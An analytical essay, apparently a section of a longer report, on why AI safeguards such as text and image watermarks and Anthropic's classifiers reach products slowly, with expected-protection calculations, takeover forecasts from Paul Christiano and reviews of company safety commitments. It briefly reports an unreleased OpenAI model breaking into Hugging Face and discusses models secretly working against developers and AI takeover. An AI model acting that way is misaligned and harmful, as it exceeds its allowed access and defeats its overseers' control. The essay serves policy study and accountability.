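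Positive results for images have similar limits. OpenAI's checking page can confirm that an image came from OpenAI's tools, but not who made it or whether a caption describes it fairly. The record on a file from Claude shows only that Claude processed it, so a chart of real hospital data can carry the same record as a chart of made-up data.

### What a negative result shows

A negative watermark test can't show that a person wrote a text. The text may come from another company's model or an older model without a watermark, it may be too short to test, or someone may have reworded it. For this reason, OpenAI's page for checking images and audio reports no conclusion when it finds no mark.

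A negative result from a watermark detector is weak evidence that AI didn't write an essay. Suppose AI wrote 40 of a class's 100 essays, and 20 of those 40 carry a watermark that the school can check. A detector that finds 80% of watermarked essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others leaves about 83 essays unflagged. AI wrote about 24 of these, or 29%. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that AI wrote a given essay only from 40% to 29%.

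People may treat a missing watermark or label as much stronger evidence than it is. Mowshowitz's main concern about watermarks is that a cheat could remove the mark and then use the negative result as a defence. People who get used to seeing labels on AI images may also assume that an unlabelled image is real. If platforms label only 30% of AI content, that assumption would be wrong for the other 70%.

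Careful explanations from the companies can't fully solve this. United Nations University points out that professors, hiring managers and courts act on results without reading Anthropic's help page. If a detector stated its limits next to each result, more of these people would see them, though not those who hear about the result second-hand.

### Whether imperfect marks are worth having

Mowshowitz thinks these problems are manageable, because extra effort deters most people from passing off AI text as their own. Removing a watermark takes effort and makes it hard to claim innocence afterwards. He compares this with the detector Pangram. Anyone can test a text with it and reword the text until it passes, but in his experience almost nobody does, and people "just... get caught".

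The cases he has seen leave out people who successfully reworded their text, because they weren't caught. His broader point is still plausible, because many people use AI to save time, and a watermark that takes work to remove cancels some of that saving. If a tool makes removal quick and easy, the deterrent will mostly disappear.

In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Masnick (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that the harms of marking fall mostly on people who use AI properly. Someone who wants to deceive has a reason to remove the mark, while someone who used Claude for an honest translation may not know it is there. If employers and teachers treat every positive result as misconduct, the honest user could suffer more than the cheat.

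The value of an imperfect watermark therefore depends on what people use it for. A researcher estimating how much of the web is AI-generated can tolerate some wrong results and correct for known error rates, but a university deciding whether to expel a student can't risk a wrong result. In 2024, Srinivasan similarly expected watermarks to help identify most content from popular models but to be of limited use when the stakes are high.

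### Whether companies should have waited for the whole chain

These weaknesses could justify OpenAI's decision to hold back its watermark. If few people could use a detector and those who did might misread the results, a release in 2023 would have done little immediate good. An incomplete system can also mislead people, for example when viewers take a missing label as a sign that an image is real.

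The problem with this argument is that every company in the chain can make it. Platforms have little reason to build labels for records that few files carry, and generator makers have little reason to attach records that platforms remove.

Suppose a marked AI image gets a label only if three steps work: the mark survives until upload, the platform reads it, and the platform displays a label. If each step works for 20% of the images that reach it, a company that starts marking all its images gets labels onto only 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If each step works for 80%, the company gets labels onto 51%. When the steps rarely work, the first company to act achieves very little, even if everyone would benefit from the complete chain. The chain won't get built if every company waits for the others to act first.

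The image tools developed because companies started marking images without waiting for a universal detector. OpenAI was already adding metadata and Google's watermark to its images when Google opened its portal to everyone in October. If OpenAI had waited, there would have been no marked OpenAI images for a universal detector to find.

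## What the delays imply for relying on safety research at AI companies

A safeguard protects nobody until a product uses it, so the delays are a reason to give AI companies' safety research less weight when judging how safe their products are. The companies publish a lot of this research, and outsiders often treat it as a sign of product safety. A short calculation shows how much to discount it.

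### How much protection to expect

The harm that a new technique can be expected to prevent depends on the research, on the company's decision to release it and on where the technique runs:

expected protection = chance that the technique works × chance that it ships in time × share of use it covers

The chance of shipping is for techniques that work, and the share of use is for techniques that ship in time.

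Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technique has an 80% chance of working and, if it works, a 40% chance of shipping in time, after which it covers half of all use. The expected protection is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16, so on average the technique prevents 16% of the harm it targets, not the 80% someone would expect from the research alone.

| Improvement | Calculation | Expected protection |
|---|---|---|
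| None | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.16 |
| The technique is certain to work | 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| The technique covers all use | 0.8 × 0.4 × 1 | 0.32 |
| A working technique is certain to ship in time | 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.40 |

In this example, perfect research would add only 4 percentage points, while guaranteeing that a technique ships in time would add 24. The chance of shipping in time is the smallest factor, so it has the most room for improvement.

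For other problems, the research itself may be the weakest factor, and faster release would help little if there were nothing worth releasing. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. According to Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

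Coverage is easy to overestimate because people who want to do harm can switch to an unprotected product. If half of the would-be attackers on protected products switched, real coverage in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and expected protection from 0.16 to 0.08.

Safeguards also matter when a company uses its own models internally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, notes that OpenAI finished external testing of a model only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to its internal use. A safeguard that runs only in products would not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

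### A four-year delay and a three-year forecast

How soon safety techniques need to reach products depends on when the harm might come. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He estimated the odds as "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In a later interview, he put the risk over the next year at closer to 10% than 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

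If the risk is spread evenly over the next 36 months, a safeguard that ships after four months, as Anthropic's first classifiers did, is in place for 89% of it. One that ships after a year is in place for 67%, and one that takes as long as OpenAI's watermark misses all or nearly all of it. If much of the risk comes later in the period, as Christiano expects, a short delay would matter somewhat less.

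His forecast is one expert's judgement, and many people would give a lower figure. But even on a slower forecast, with the same risk spread evenly over ten years, a technique delayed by four years would arrive too late to reduce 40% of it.

A text watermark wouldn't stop an AI takeover, so delays in deploying watermarks matter here only if companies might be as slow to deploy safeguards that could help stop one.

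### Safeguards for companies in a hurry

Some AI safety researchers expect competition to rule out long delays and large costs, so they want research to concentrate on cheap, convenient safeguards. The formula shows why this can make sense. An expensive technique with a 90% chance of working, a 10% chance of shipping in time and full coverage has an expected protection of 0.09. A cheaper one with a 50% chance of working, a 70% chance of shipping in time and 60% coverage has an expected protection of 0.21.

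The same researchers doubt that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases, which are detailed, auditable arguments that a system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For a highly capable model, a company would have to show that the best state hackers could not steal it and that the model was not secretly working against its developers. If this took years, careful companies would behave much like careless ones, because waiting would put them out of the race and their leaders might believe that a careful company does more good by staying at the front.

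On this view, people have reasons not to say so openly. Employees would make their company look reckless if they described how little delay it would accept. Outsiders worry that if they discuss only measures that are easy to adopt, the public will stop asking for better ones.

The companies' recent behaviour mostly fits this prediction. The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least months, and possibly six to 12 months. He admits few people share his view.

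A company may not use a safeguard even if it is cheap to run. OpenAI's watermark needed little computing power, but the company's managers hesitated to release it because they feared losing customers. Researchers who want a company to adopt their work therefore have to consider its customers and staff as well as the cost of computing. That cost can also fall after a company adopts a safeguard, as it did with Anthropic's classifiers.

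Planning only for reluctant companies is also risky, because an accident or a new law can suddenly change what they accept. OpenAI, for example, added expensive monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. If nobody had worked on expensive safeguards, none would be ready when companies became willing to use them. Some research on them is worth doing as insurance, even if most of it goes unused.

### Whether companies will do the research they plan

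Several plans for making very capable AI safe depend on research that doesn't exist yet. They propose building AI about as capable as a human researcher and having it do much of the work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Critics question whether companies would use it for that. Companies already employ many excellent human researchers and assign most of them to making models more capable. A company whose nearest rival is a few months behind will have the same reason to assign AI researchers to that work.

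The closest precedent is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly never received close to the computing power OpenAI had promised it. If a company has only a 50% chance of doing the planned research, the expected protection in the first example halves to 0.08.

The best reply is that companies may not need to change their priorities. If a company devotes 5% of its research to alignment and AI makes all research ten times as productive, it gets ten times as much alignment research. Alignment could gain more than other work if a chip shortage slows capabilities development first. Whether 5% is enough depends on how much harder alignment becomes as models improve, which nobody knows.

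### When only careful companies adopt a safeguard

Safety research could even increase the total risk if only careful companies use it. New safeguards slow those companies down, which lets reckless companies that ignore the research move ahead. The reckless companies then attract more investment and use their better models to improve the next ones, so their lead grows and the least careful companies eventually have the most capable AI.

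Suppose a careful company has 60% of the market and a reckless one has 40%. For the same amount of use, the careful company's product causes 1 unit of harm and the reckless company's causes 3, so the market average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 units. A new safeguard then halves the harm from the careful company's product.

| Careful company's market share after adopting the safeguard | Average harm |
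|---|---|
| 60% (no customers lost) | 1.5 |
| 48% | 1.8 (no change) |
| 40% | 2.0 |

In this example, the safeguard does more good than harm unless the careful company loses more than 12 percentage points of market share. Anthropic lost few if any business customers over its watermark, and its newer classifiers add only about 1% to computing costs. One safeguard of this kind is unlikely to reduce a company's market share by close to 12 points, although a long pause might.

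The argument also implies that careful companies should fall behind, which hasn't happened so far. The three companies with the best grades in the Index (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are also among the most successful. But the highest overall grade was only a C+, so the leaders' caution may not yet have been enough to slow them down. Successful companies can also afford larger safety teams.

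People who make this argument want more effort put into laws that bind every company and less reliance on research that companies are free to ignore. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly concludes from the Index that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

### How unused research can still help

The company that pays for research isn't always the first to use it. The watermark that Aaronson designed at OpenAI spread through his talks and other researchers' papers. Google adopted a version of it about two years before OpenAI released its own, and Anthropic adopted one about two months before OpenAI did.

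To allow for this, the formula has to sum over every company that might use the technique. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a technique has an 80% chance of working.

| Company | Share of use | Chance of shipping in time | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that paid for the research | 50% | 10% | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| First rival | 25% | 60% | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Second rival | 25% | 40% | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
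| Total | | | 0.24 |

The research is worth six times as much as you would estimate from the first company's behaviour alone. Researchers also take their expertise with them when they change companies, as Jan Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

A published technique also gives lawmakers something feasible to require, as Google's watermark may have done for the EU's marking rule. But proof that a technique works is not always enough to get lawmakers to require it. California exempted text even though a method for marking it existed.

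When a company doesn't use a technique it developed, others can pick it up only if the company lets its researchers talk about it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that AI researchers published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding work for competitive reasons.

### Why watermarks are a poor guide to catastrophic risks

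A text watermark mainly helps teachers and readers, so a company loses little by leaving it out. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developers' control, the company could lose its customers, its licence to operate and possibly everything it owns. In an AI takeover, its staff would be in as much danger as anyone else. Companies therefore have more reason to act quickly on these risks, and will probably handle them better than the four-year delay for text watermarks suggests.

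A company would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe its model caused. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage to the world is $1 trillion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 billion would cost shareholders more than it saved them, even though it would prevent $1 trillion in expected damage.

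One proposed remedy is strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its product causes even if the company was not careless. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that it might not work and could hold back open-source AI. It also wouldn't fully solve the problem in the example, because a court can't collect $100 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion. For the largest risks, a rule that applies before release is more useful than a claim for damages afterwards.

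Catastrophic risks are in some respects harder to deal with than undetected AI text. A company can improve a weak watermark after release, and the essays it missed in the meantime do limited damage, but the company may not get a chance to fix a safeguard that fails to prevent an AI takeover. Protecting only some models is also less useful, since a single unprotected model could be enough to cause the catastrophe.

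### What companies study and which promises they keep

Surveys of many companies help check conclusions drawn from a few well-known cases. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI written at five leading companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies increasingly focused on work done before release, such as training models to behave well and testing them.

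The researchers also searched the titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities' covered these subjects. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, the kind of work Anthropic's classifiers do.

Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial incentives for the gap. A company has the best data on how its product affects people but the most to lose from publishing bad news. Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because universities did only slightly better. Strauss and colleagues also attribute the gap to how rarely outside researchers can get the data. Keyword searches miss some papers, and a company can run a good filter without writing about it, so the figures are a better measure of what researchers publish than of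 what protects users.

Companies' safety promises are easier to check. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

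The companies did best on the promise to mark AI-generated content, averaging 92%. But that promise covered only audio and visual content, and many companies met it automatically because they made no models that produce either. OpenAI got full marks while its text watermark was still unused. A company can fully keep its promise without deploying a working safeguard that the promise doesn't mention.

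Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have had good security but chose not to describe it. High scores were not very reassuring either. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the three best on this promise, at 67%, and in November 2026 Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both companies' systems.

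The Index, which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, is more recent and more critical. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. The Index praised Google DeepMind's watermarks but gave the company a C overall. The grades are averages of expert opinion, and the institute that publishes them campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Still, Christiano reached a similar view from inside the industry. When he joined the board, he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

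### What to ask a company

An outsider who reads about a promising safety technique can ask the company five questions. The last column answers them for OpenAI's text watermark.

| Question | Why it matters | textGrain |
|---|---|---|
| When did it first run in a product? | A successful test can come years earlier | October 2026 |
| Is it on by default? | Many customers never change a setting | In the EU, for eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex; API customers have to turn it on |
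| How much use does it cover? | People who want to do harm can move to unprotected products | Only selected API models at launch, and no default outside the EU |
| How well does it work in realistic conditions? | Laboratory tests can leave out long prompts, editing and attacks | Finds about 80% of 200-token psychology passages, but only 17% of 400-token texts after synonyms replace a quarter of the words |
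| When may the company weaken or remove it? | A safeguard can disappear after the publicity has passed | In the EU, OpenAI would have to mark text in some other way |

When companies answer questions about coverage, it is useful for them to give the share of all use that is covered, including their own use of unreleased models. When they answer questions about performance, they should include the false positive rate and say who ran the test. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly on how they have kept their promises, for example after six months, in enough detail for others to check.

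Companies are often vaguest about when they may withdraw a safeguard. Anthropic kept the option of removing its classifiers if a model turned out not to need them, which is reasonable if the company shows its evidence. OpenAI has its marginal-risk clause, and the Index criticises the company for letting its leaders overrule its safety advisory group. The Index also found that companies rarely state risk limits as numbers. An outsider should therefore ask what measurement would justify removing a safeguard, who would decide, and whether the company would announce the removal beforehand.
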